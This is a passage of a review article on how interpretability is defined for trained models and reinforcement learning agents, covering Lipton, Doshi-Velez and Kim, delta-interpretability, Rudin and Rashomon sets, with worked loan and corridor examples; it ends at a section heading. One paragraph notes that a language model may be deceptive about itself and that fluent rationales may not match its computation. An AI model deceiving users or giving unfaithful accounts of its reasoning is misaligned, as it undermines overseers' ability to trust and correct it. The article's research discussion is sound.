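# Definitions of interpretability and classifications of interpretation methods, for trained models and reinforcement learning agents

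## What is being defined, and why a definition was sought

In machine learning, interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand what a trained system does, how it does it, or why it gave one answer and not another. Such systems can be hard to understand because engineers choose only their general form, and a training procedure sets their many adjustable numbers, called parameters, from data or by trial and error. A modern neural network has millions or billions of parameters, and a person learns almost nothing by reading them one by one. Researchers have developed many methods for making trained systems easier to understand. A few have tried to define exactly what such a method must achieve, but they have not agreed. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) still call it an open question which formal conditions make a model interpretable.

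### Models and agents

A supervised model is a function from inputs to outputs. Developers train it on a large set of examples, each pairing an input with the correct output. The training procedure searches for parameters that reproduce these pairs and, ideally, also work for new inputs. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, treat a model as a fixed function f of an input x. They argue that once training has set the parameters, the model differs from a physicist's formula only in size and form.

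A reinforcement learning agent acts, and its actions change what it meets next. The standard description of its situation is a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- a set of states, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions it can take;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action;
- a reward function, which assigns a number to each step.

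"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's policy, usually written π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward, often with later rewards counting for less.

A policy is a function from states to actions, so much of what people say about supervised models also applies to it. But it is trained on rewards that may come many steps later, not on the right action for each state. The policy's actions also determine which states come up, so a person can understand each action and still not see where a sequence of them leads.

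### What the training objective leaves out

Training a supervised model means searching for the parameters that minimise prediction error. Barbiero and colleagues observe that this formulation has little bearing on how easily anyone can understand the resulting function. The same is true of training an agent to maximise reward. This matters because people want more than low error or high reward.

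Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traced the demand for interpretability to goals that the usual measures of a supervised model leave out. Those measures need only the model's predictions and the correct answers, so a hospital or court that asks for an interpretation as well as a good score presumably cares about something the score does not measure. Lipton's example is a hiring algorithm, which should serve productivity, ethics and the law at once, although nobody knows how to write the ethics as a function to maximise. He left reinforcement learning out of scope apart from some closing remarks, but he doubted that it would escape the difficulty, since an agent also needs a single well-defined number to maximise.

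He sorted the reasons people give for wanting interpretability into five: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. If trust means confidence that a model is accurate, test scores already provide it and interpretation adds nothing. Trust requires more than accuracy only if it means something like willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Researchers interested in causality hope that interpreting a model that has learned only associations will suggest causes they can then test by experiment. Informativeness matters when, for example, a doctor wants to see similar past cases along with a diagnosis. Fairness is a concern because a model that predicts who will reoffend can score well and still discriminate by race.

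The most instructive case concerns transferability, the hope that a model will work outside the conditions it was trained in. A model that predicted death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was correct in the data because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might have withheld the care that made the prediction true. Testing the model on the same kind of data would not have exposed the problem, but a person who could see how the model used asthma might have caught it.

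Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this gap "incompleteness in the problem formalization". They distinguish it from uncertainty, such as that in an estimate of a missile's position, which engineers can quantify and reason with. Incompleteness means that part of the problem is missing from the mathematical formulation. For example, nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail, so safety testing stays incomplete. A lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will keep taking the drug. They see no need for explanation when errors have no significant consequences or when long use has shown a system to be reliable, as in postal code sorting.

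This makes interpretability a substitute for checks that no one can write down, so it needs a standard of its own. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who define interpretability by what a human can understand, found that the field mostly relied on researchers knowing it when they saw it. That may be enough for a single model, but it gives no way to compare a model that uses few input features with one that relies on a few typical examples, or to tell whether either would help a doctor as much as an auditor.

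### Several meanings under one word

Lipton found it odd that papers kept claiming their models were interpretable without saying what that meant. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or there was no definition. After reading the literature, he concluded that the word covered several distinct ideas, which he divided into two groups. The first is transparency, which concerns how the model works, and the second is post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else a person can learn from the model after training, perhaps without seeing how it works. He did not consider this division absolute.

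Transparency has three senses in his account. One is simulatability, which applies to the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. What counts as reasonable is a judgement, but human limits keep the range fairly narrow. Size can mean the size of the whole model or the amount of computation needed for one output. For example, a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, may have thousands of branches while any one case passes through only ten. In the sense of simulatability, no type of model is inherently interpretable, and a deep enough tree is harder to follow than a compact neural network.

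A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation, such as a decision tree branch for "blood pressure over 150". Lipton warned against taking such explanations at face value. In a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or infancy. Requiring decomposability can also reduce accuracy. Owen Shen, in The Gradient's *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, trained small decision trees to recognise handwritten digits. A tree of depth three reached 33% accuracy on its training data using five features that a person can name, such as width and number of corners, compared with 50% for a tree of the same depth using raw pixel values. He picked the features by hand for a demonstration, and better ones might have narrowed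 the difference.

Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution. Deep networks had no comparable guarantee when Lipton wrote. He added that humans have none of these three forms of transparency.

Post-hoc explanation is modelled on the way people give reasons for their decisions afterwards. Lipton's examples include explanations in words, pictures of what a network has learned, accounts of a single decision, and lists of similar cases. These methods can be applied to an opaque model without reducing its accuracy, but their explanations can be misleading. Lipton describes a system in which a separate model puts a reinforcement learning agent's strategy into words. Because this model learns from human players' explanations, its sentences may be plausible without describing what the agent is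 doing. He compares this to admissions officers who credit an applicant's "leadership" when the real reason is race or gender.

Two of his conclusions have held up. First, the common belief that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks is true or false depending on the sense of "interpretable". Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but they can lose simulatability when they have very many inputs, and decomposability when engineers have heavily processed those inputs. Second, anyone making a claim about interpretability therefore has to define the term first.

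Later authors kept Lipton's three terms but changed their meanings. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests them, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That does not follow from Lipton's definitions. A network with two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand, yet its training procedure may not be guaranteed to reach the same solution twice. The nesting fits better with *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), where algorithmic transparency means an open mathematical path from input to output and does not concern learning.

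### Interpretability, explainability, transparency

Lipton used the single term "interpretability" for everything. Other authors use two or three terms and draw the boundaries between them in different places. For Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability concerns a model's structure, meaning whether a person can follow or approximate how the output arises. Explainability, for them, is the further step of connecting that structure with what scientists already know about the subject.

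The US standards institute NIST nearly reverses this usage. In its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, transparency concerns "what happened" in a system, explainability concerns "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability concerns "why", including what the decision means for the user. An earlier NIST report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), illustrates the distinction with a car's warning light. The explanation is that the car's program detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic. An account of the mechanism therefore counts as interpretability in the physics review and as explainability at NIST.

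Specialists also use the terms differently in conversation. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 researchers and practitioners in that field. Seven used "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, and ten tied interpretability to a model's inner workings. The sample is too small to establish which usage prevails, but all 15 had at least two years' experience in the area. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds the same inconsistency in the published literature.

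From here on, this report uses "interpretability" as the broad term, though its exact meaning is disputed. "Transparency" means understanding a system through its own workings. A "post-hoc explanation" is an account of a trained system's behaviour that someone produces after training, without changing the system. "Explainability" appears only where an author uses it, in that author's sense.

### A loan rule and a corridor

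Such varied definitions are easier to compare on objects simple enough to check by hand, such as a rule for granting loans. In the 2018 revision of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton mentions a refused applicant who wants to know the reasoning, either to strengthen the next application or to contest a mistaken premise. Broniatowski notes that US law requires a creditor who refuses an application to disclose the principal reasons.

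Suppose a lender looks at three yes-or-no facts: whether the applicant has a steady income, whether the applicant's debt is low, and whether there is a guarantor, someone who promises to pay if the borrower does not. The rule is:

approve when (steady income AND low debt) OR guarantor

Two small neural networks compute this rule. Each has two hidden units, which are intermediate values between the inputs and the output, and every unit is either on (1) or off (0). In Network 1, one hidden unit comes on for "income and low debt", the other comes on for "guarantor", and the network outputs "approve" when at least one is on. In Network 2, one hidden unit comes on for "income or guarantor", the other comes on for "low debt or guarantor", and the network outputs "approve" only when both are on.

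| Income | Low debt | Guarantor | Network 1: income and low debt | Network 1: guarantor | Network 2: income or guarantor | Network 2: low debt or guarantor | Decision of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |
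| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |

The networks give the same decision on all eight possible inputs, so a person who could only submit applications and read the decisions could not tell which one the lender runs. The networks differ in their hidden units. In Network 1, these have the same values for all three refused applicants, but their values for applicants approved on income and debt differ from those for applicants approved because they have a guarantor. In Network 2, the hidden units have the same values for all five approved applicants, but their values differ from one refused applicant to another.

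The other object is an agent in a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. It starts in cell 3 and can step left or right. Reaching a coin brings the only reward and ends the episode. A state consists of the agent's cell and the coin's cell. One policy always steps right, and another always steps toward the coin. Throughout training the coin is in cell 5, so the two policies choose the same action in every cell and collect the same reward after two steps, and nothing in training favours either. Their actions differ only when the coin is to the agent's left. If the coin is in cell 1, the coin-seeking policy goes left and reaches it, while the other walks to the right-hand end.

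The corridor is a reduced version of a published experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters placed it at random, the agents generally ran past it to the end. They did not match the always-right policy exactly, since they missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar result, in which a trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a script that made rightward moves at random. This small advantage may come entirely from skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than any attraction to the coin.

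Training with the coin in different places breaks the tie between the two policies. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found them everywhere. In the corridor, the coin has to move further, because in cell 4 it is still to the agent's right. Only episodes with the coin in cell 1 or 2 would give the two policies different rewards.

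## Interpretability as what a person learns from a model

Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability in machine learning as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", adapting a dictionary entry for "interpret". They acknowledged that explanation still lacked a formal definition and instead proposed experiments, mostly on people, to show which explanations work.

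Other definitions are also based on human understanding. For Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, interpretability is "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". *Explain To Decide* (2023) traces the idea to Biran and Cotton, who called a system interpretable if a human can understand its operations. Because Miller's definition is a matter of degree, it can be used to compare models. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) calls one model more interpretable than another if people find its decisions easier to understand. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, instead ask whether a user can predict the result, which is easier to test. Their method describes a dataset by typical examples plus "criticism", meaning examples that the typical ones fail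 to represent.

The case for such definitions starts from the purpose of an interpretation, which is to help a person notice when the formulation of a problem leaves something out, as it did with the asthma patients. An account of the model that nobody can follow does not help with that, even if it is accurate. *Explanation for Whom?* gives the example of a developer and a regulator who read the same chart of influential inputs and disagree about whether it has explained anything. Researchers usually grade such a chart on its faithfulness (how well it matches what the system computes), its sparsity (how few elements it uses) and its stability, none of which depends on the question the regulator wanted to answer.

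Defining interpretability by what a person learns also lets researchers compare different kinds of explanation. An experimenter can give one group of readers a list of weighted features and another group a set of typical cases, then count how many of the model's decisions each group predicts correctly. However, interpretability then depends on the person as well as the model. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021), which uses nearly the same definition as Miller, lists the observer's background and goal among the things that determine how well an explanation works.

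### Testing with people and without them

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation. The most demanding, application-grounded evaluation, tests explanations with real users doing the real task. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, the experimenter measures how well doctors diagnose patients with it, and compares that with how well explanations written by people help other people do the same task.

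Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. The experimenter can ask them to pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would change it. With the loan rule, a forward question might concern an applicant who has a guarantor but also has high debt and no steady income, and the correct answer would be "approve". A counterfactual question might ask how a refused applicant with only a steady income could get the loan, and either low debt or a guarantor would be correct.

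Functionally-grounded evaluation measures the quality of an explanation by a formal proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree, without experiments on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once such experiments have validated the proxy, though they also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. They ask researchers to match the evaluation to the claim. Researchers who claim that a method helps doctors should test it on doctors or on a closely related task, but those who claim to have found a faster way to fit small trees need only measure the trees.

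Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest hypotheses, to be tested by experiment, about what might make an explanation easy or hard to understand. One factor is the number and form of its "cognitive chunks", the basic units in which a person takes it in. These units depend on the person's expertise, so a clinician may treat autism and ADHD as one group of developmental conditions. A clinician may also prefer a larger model that confirms known facts to a smaller, more opaque one.

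The choice of test cases can matter as much as the level of evaluation. Suppose one volunteer concludes that the corridor agent always steps right, and another concludes that it steps toward the coin. At least one of them is wrong, but forward simulation cannot show which if every test case has the coin in cell 5, as in training, because both volunteers will make the same predictions.

### Delta-interpretability

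Experiments on people are expensive, and understanding has no unit of measurement. In *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017) kept the idea of an audience but no longer required it to be human. They call the audience a "target model", which may be a person, a linear model or a decision tree, and measure only how much its performance changes. They expanded the framework in *TIP* (2018).

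Let M be the target model, H the class of models it belongs to (for instance, all linear models over a given set of features), and e(M) its expected error on some chosen distribution of cases. A procedure is δ-interpretable if it produces a model M′ that is also in H and satisfies

e(M′) ≤ δ · e(M)

A δ of 1 guarantees only that the error has not grown, and values nearer 0 are better. Any procedure that satisfies the inequality for one δ also satisfies it for every larger δ, so the smallest δ that satisfies it is the informative one. The measure is global if the distribution covers all cases and more local if it concentrates on one region.

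Dhurandhar and colleagues compare the procedure to a teacher, the target model to a student, and the person assessing interpretability to the student's parent. The parent tests the student before and after the lesson. The researchers argue that unless the parent and student can already communicate, a change in performance is the only sign that the teacher conveyed anything. The 2017 paper adds that improvement on a task should be required because otherwise any statement would count as an explanation of anything else.

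The class H has to stay fixed because otherwise a procedure could reduce the error by replacing the linear model with a deep network. With H fixed, the procedure must supply information in a form the target model can use. For a linear model, that can include which features to use and how to weight them, but not how two features interact. Fixing H also connects δ to human readers, because if people can read every model in H, they can read the improved one.

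Dhurandhar and colleagues apply the restriction loosely. One of their examples is a linear model that predicts healthcare costs from 32 groups of diagnoses, with an average error of 103.64% of the mean cost. Other researchers added 19 finer diagnostic variables and reduced the error to 95.83%, slightly better than a complex model with 264 diagnostic variables (96.52%). This gives a δ of 0.925. Dhurandhar and colleagues concede that a linear model with 19 extra inputs belongs to a larger class in the standard mathematical sense, but they treat the class as unchanged because experts can still understand the longer list. The choice of H therefore still depends on a judgement about what people can understand.

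A second definition adds a complex model, from which the procedure derives information I. The resulting target, M(I), must be in H and satisfy e(M(I)) ≤ δ · e(M). In the 2017 paper, the complex model is δ-interpretable if a suitable procedure exists, whereas in the 2018 paper the procedure is δ-interpretable relative to the pair of models. The later wording is better, because the earlier one makes an opaque network interpretable as long as useful information could be extracted from it, even if nobody knows how.

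### Odours, wafers and a teacher who is too good

In most of their experiments, the information is the complex model's confidence. A training label gives only the right answer for an example, but a complex model can also estimate how likely that answer is, such as 55% or 99%. The procedure weights each training example by this confidence and retrains the simple model, so that clearer cases have more influence on it.

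One experiment predicted whether a molecule smells pleasant or unpleasant, using a public dataset of several hundred molecules with thousands of chemical features and odour ratings averaged over almost 50 people. The complex model, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), had an error of 0.24. The target model was a lasso, a linear model that relies on few features, and its error fell from 0.32 to 0.26, for a δ of 0.81. A variant of the weighting reduced the error only to 0.27, for a δ of 0.84, so the measure ranks it lower. The experimenters then showed the top five features to specialists, who recognised them as describing the molecule's shape and its transfer of charge, and further studies followed. People learned something only in this second step, which δ does not measure.

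The manufacturing experiment used 5,104 measurements of each of 100,023 wafers from a semiconductor plant to predict whether the amount of metal etched was too low, within specification or too high. A neural network was right 91.2% of the time, but the engineer was more comfortable with decision trees. Confidence weighting raised a tree's accuracy from 74.3% to 77.1%, for a δ of 0.89, which was still far below the network's accuracy. Distillation, in which a simpler model learns to imitate a more complex one, reached 75.6% and a δ of 0.95.

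In another manufacturing case, the target was an engineer. Dhurandhar and colleagues gave him a list of at most four rules drawn from 8,926 wafers. He traced a problem to certain gas flows and fixed it, and the share of good wafers rose from 80% to 81%. If bad wafers count as errors, the error rate fell from 20% to 19%, a ratio of 0.95. This was a success on a real task, but no one can say what class of models an engineer belongs to, or whether he was still in that class after seeing the rules.

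In a test on handwritten digits, five networks of different sizes each taught the same small model, and the most accurate network was not the best teacher. It was also the largest, with about 1.2 million parameters, and gave a δ of 0.98, while a network with about 50,000 parameters gave a better δ of 0.95. The largest network was almost completely certain about nearly 98% of the examples, so the weights it gave them were nearly equal and carried little information. A different procedure might have extracted more information from it.

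Dhurandhar and colleagues also wanted the improvement to survive changes in the data. They compare the error on an ordinary test sample, e_T, with the error on an altered one, e_R, and call a procedure (δ, γ)-interpretable if it meets the first condition on the test sample and also satisfies

e_R(M′) − e_T(M′) ≤ γ · (e_R(M) − e_T(M))

On simulated data, their procedure raised a linear model's accuracy from 76.6% to 78.2%. When they flipped some of the labels, the improved model lost 6.0 points and the original lost 5.6. This gives a δ of 0.931 and a γ of 1.071, so the improved model is more accurate but slightly more fragile. In experiments without a robustness test, the two samples are identical, so both sides of the inequality are zero and any γ would satisfy it. They record γ as 0 in these cases, which does not indicate perfect robustness.

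### An adviser who never saw the model

We can compute δ for the loan rule by assuming that the reader can only use rules based on one of the three facts and that all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. The reader begins with "approve if steady income". This rule wrongly approves the applicant who has an income but neither low debt nor a guarantor, and wrongly refuses the two who have a guarantor but no income, for 3 errors in 8. A procedure then teaches the reader "approve if guarantor", which fails only for the applicant with income and low debt but no guarantor. The error rate falls to 1 in 8, so δ is 1/3. No single-fact rule does better, and this reader couldn't use a rule that combines income and low debt.

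The score depends heavily on which applicants it includes. Among the four without a guarantor, the old rule wrongly approves one and the new rule wrongly refuses one, so δ is 1. For a refused applicant who cannot find a guarantor, the lesson is therefore no more useful than the old rule, despite its good overall score.

If the advice came instead from a retired loan officer who has never seen the lender's network and only knows that lenders like guarantors, the reader would improve by the same amount. Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge that, under their general definition, a procedure may act as an oracle that conjures up useful information. Their second definition requires the information to come from the complex model, but information from another source can also satisfy the inequality.

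In the lending example, the reader's task is to match the lender's decisions, so improving at the task means agreeing more with the model. On other tasks, a person can come to agree more with the model without improving. A doctor who learns that the pneumonia model predicts a lower risk for asthma patients, and believes it, will get better at predicting deaths in the hospital's records but worse at deciding whom to treat first. The same accurate explanation could then have a δ below 1 for predicting deaths and above 1 for deciding whom to treat. Dhurandhar and colleagues would call such a teacher interpretable but bad, which suggests that δ mixes how well a person learns the lesson with how good the lesson is.

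Choosing a different error can repair the definition. In one of the paper's examples, the complex model is a random forest that predicts diabetes, and decision trees are scored by how often they agree with the forest. A standard tree agreed 85% of the time and a tree extracted from the forest agreed 94% of the time, so disagreement fell from 0.15 to 0.06 and δ is 0.4. With this kind of error, the retired officer meets the definition only if the advice happens to be right about this particular lender. δ-interpretability then comes close to forward simulation and to the criterion of Kim, Khanna and Koyejo. It still does not distinguish between the two loan networks, since they make the same decisions.

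### When the reader lacks the concept

Fixing H also fixes the reader's concepts. Several recent authors object that the reader could learn new ones. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) criticizes the way machines produce explanations with little regard for whom they are for. *Position* (Ayonrinde, 2025) describes interpretability as a two-way communication problem. A good explanation has to be faithful to the model, understandable to the interpreter and effectively communicated, but current work on the internal mechanisms of networks concentrates on faithfulness. As one remedy, Ayonrinde proposes teaching the interpreter some of the model's concepts before using them in explanations.

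*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Its evidence includes AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess to a superhuman level. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, checked that another AI system could learn them, and turned them into puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. All four did better after studying the puzzles. This is close to a δ experiment with human targets, but it compared the four players only with their own earlier scores, so it cannot rule out an effect of practice.

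The puzzles avoided the need for a shared language, whereas Hewitt and colleagues propose extending the language with new words for machine concepts. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. To find out what Gemma, a Google language model, rates as a good answer, they had it score its own answers and trained a word to favour the highest-scoring ones over the lowest. When asked for extremely "good" answers in this new sense, Gemma produced ones it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for extremely "not good" ones. The "not good" reply to a request for a tiramisu recipe was a refusal, as Gemma's lowest-scoring answers often were. The gap in scores is small, and the experiment measured Gemma's behaviour, not anyone's understanding. A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), tested whether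 models could describe such words themselves. One model correctly described a word trained to produce wrong answers, but for some words, some questions produced no useful description.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, argue for "agentic interpretability", in which a language model talks with the user, keeps track of what the user knows, and offers help unasked, so that the user comes to understand the model better. Their examples are hypothetical. They acknowledge that the approach may miss important behaviour if the model is deceptive, and that models often have little insight into why they behave as they do. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a fluent rationale may not reflect the computation behind an answer, and that results are hard to reproduce because the interpretation depends on the path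 the conversation took. Kim and colleagues had already raised the problem of reproducibility, and they suggest using language models as stand-ins for users in early tests and ending each conversation with a written summary that other people can check.

New concepts can also make δ misleading. If the one-fact reader of the loan rule is given a new word, "fundable", for applicants who meet the full condition, then "approve if fundable" makes no errors and δ is 0. Yet the reader may have learned only another word for "approved". Kim and colleagues offer a suitable test. They show the person new cases, ask whether the concept applies, and compare the answers with the model's own. If nobody can query the model about the concept, they use the end task instead, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

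Other researchers require the model to adapt to the person. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) requires a machine's concepts to align with the vocabulary that a particular person already has. Barbiero and colleagues also assume the user's vocabulary is fixed, and require the model to use each term as the user understands it and to combine terms only in ways the user can manage. This seems right for a loan applicant, who shouldn't have to learn a lender's private concepts to contest a refusal. But a grandmaster studies AlphaZero in order to learn its unfamiliar concepts.

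## Interpretability as a restriction on the form of the model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using models that people can read, rather than explaining black boxes afterwards, wherever decisions have serious consequences. She describes an interpretable model as one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject. For example, a lender might require monotonicity, so that gaining a guarantor can never turn an approval into a refusal. Rudin offers no all-purpose definition because the useful constraints vary by field. For tabular data with meaningful features, she often favours sparsity, meaning that the model has few parts, because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once.

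### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. People usually explain such a model with a second, simpler one that imitates it. Rudin argues that a perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary. If the imitation agrees with the black box only 90% of the time, it misdescribes the black box in the other 10% of cases, and readers can't tell which cases those are.

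This argument works well against imitations of a whole model, but an explanation of a single decision can be exact without replacing the model. For example, "You have a guarantor, and the lender approves everyone who has one" is true of both loan networks, even though it leaves out how the lender treats applicants without a guarantor.

An imitation can also reproduce a model's outputs while relying on different features. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores and found that the linear model depended on race. It concluded that COMPAS also depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may reflect race only because race is correlated with age and criminal history.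 The formula is secret, so she presents this only as a possibility, but ProPublica's method could not rule it out.

Secrecy and complexity also cause practical problems. The COMPAS score doesn't include how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for that themselves, and Rudin thinks many may not know this. The score is also calculated from more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake (about 73% if the mistakes are independent). A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS does.

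### Readability as part of the training problem

Rudin and several colleagues later wrote the idea as an optimisation problem. In the version that Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, adapt from them, training means finding the model f in a class F that minimises

(1/n) Σ l(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + C · InterpretabilityPenalty(f)

subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

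The first term is the average error over n training examples. The penalty grows as the model becomes harder to read, and C sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to reduce the penalty. The constraint excludes some models.

For the loan rule, suppose the penalty is C for each fact a rule mentions, and all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. The lender's rule makes no errors and mentions three facts, so its total is 3C. "Approve if guarantor" has a total of 1/8 + C, and approving everyone has a total of 3/8. The lender's rule therefore has the lowest total if C is below 1/16, the guarantor rule if C is between 1/16 and 1/4, and approving everyone if C is above 1/4. Rules that mention two facts are never best, because even the most accurate of them gets one kind of applicant wrong, and the guarantor rule does as well with one fact. The formula makes the trade-off between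 errors and simplicity explicit, but it doesn't determine what C should be.

Laub and colleagues let experts in each field choose the penalties and constraints. For insurance pricing, their list includes an exact account of how each factor affects the price, an account of how factors interact, a ranking of the factors by importance, and sparsity. Their model has a small neural network for each factor and for each chosen pair of factors, and it adds the networks' outputs. An actuary can plot every contribution without knowing what any single parameter does. The model predicted better than the alternatives in most of their comparisons. Laub and colleagues hope a fixed list will end disputes about whether a model is interpretable. People can use the list to check whether a model meets its requirements, though they may still disagree about what belongs on it. Developers restrict agents in a similar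 way when they write a policy as a decision tree or a short program.

### Many models that are about equally accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results mattered more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed problems in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. The most accurate models were sparse. Her claim is mainly about data with meaningful features, and she accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision. Shen's digit-recognising trees fit that pattern, since they were less accurate with features that a person could name.

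The general argument depends on how many good models there are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and five colleagues, defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose training loss is below some threshold. With f* as the best model in the class, the condition is usually

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is a fixed tolerance or a percentage of the best loss. The name goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If the set is large, it is more likely to contain a model that people can read.

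Measuring the Rashomon set directly is rarely practical. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) suggests first running several standard methods, which is easier than fitting a constrained model. If they perform about equally well without overfitting, the set may be large, and searching it for a readable model is worth the effort. In the paper's experiments, problems with large Rashomon sets had sparse, accurate models. However, similar scores are only weak evidence of a large set, because all the methods could be missing the same pattern.

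Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, ask why these sets are often large for tabular data in lending, healthcare and criminal justice. They measure the Rashomon ratio, the fraction of all models in the class that belong to the set, and find that noisier data lead to larger ratios because of the way analysts train models.

The loan example shows a simpler effect of noise. There are 256 ways to assign "approve" or "refuse" to the eight kinds of applicant. With a tolerance of 1/8, the Rashomon set contains the lender's rule and the eight functions that differ from it on one kind of applicant, or 9 of the 256. If clerks record a random quarter of the decisions incorrectly, each kind of applicant misjudged adds only 1/16 to the expected error. The same tolerance then also admits functions that differ on two kinds, and the set grows to 37.

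The argument is therefore most convincing where outcomes are hard to predict, as with loan repayment and rearrest, and less convincing for tasks such as recognising clear photographs, where the labels contain little noise.

Models in the set with the same accuracy can also refuse different people. "Approve if guarantor" wrongly refuses the applicant who has a steady income and low debt but no guarantor. "Approve if income or guarantor" accepts that person and instead makes its one error by accepting someone with an income and high debt. Semenova and colleagues measure such differences across the set and argue that they tend to increase with noise. The lender's choice of model therefore matters more under the same conditions that make a readable model easier to find.

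### Translating and reasoning

The optimisation problem leaves a blank where the constraint should go. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, try to fill it with a definition that tells developers what to build. They represent the model as a function m, the user's reasoning as a function h, and the passage from the model's terms to the user's as a translation τ. The model is interpretable for that user if, for every input x,

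τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

They call this inference equivariance and draw it as a square. The top left corner is an applicant in the model's code, for example (0, 0, 1). On one route, the network computes 1 from the code (top side), and the user translates this as "approve" (right side). On the other route, the user translates the code as "no steady income, high debt, guarantor" (left side) and then works out the decision (bottom side). The square commutes if both routes end at the same decision.

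For a user who believes the rule is "approve if guarantor", the square commutes on seven of the eight inputs and fails on the one that this rule gets wrong. Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree, so the network is partly interpretable for this user and completely interpretable for someone who knows the full rule.

This is close to forward simulation, and Barbiero and colleagues present it as a formal version of the criterion of Kim, Khanna and Koyejo. Like δ, it does not depend on the hidden units and gives both loan networks the same result. Causal abstraction, which partly inspired it, does compare internal parts. Barbiero and colleagues also accept that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and user. A second copy of an opaque network would count as such a user, so we can infer little about human understanding from the definition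 unless h is restricted.

### How concepts shorten the check

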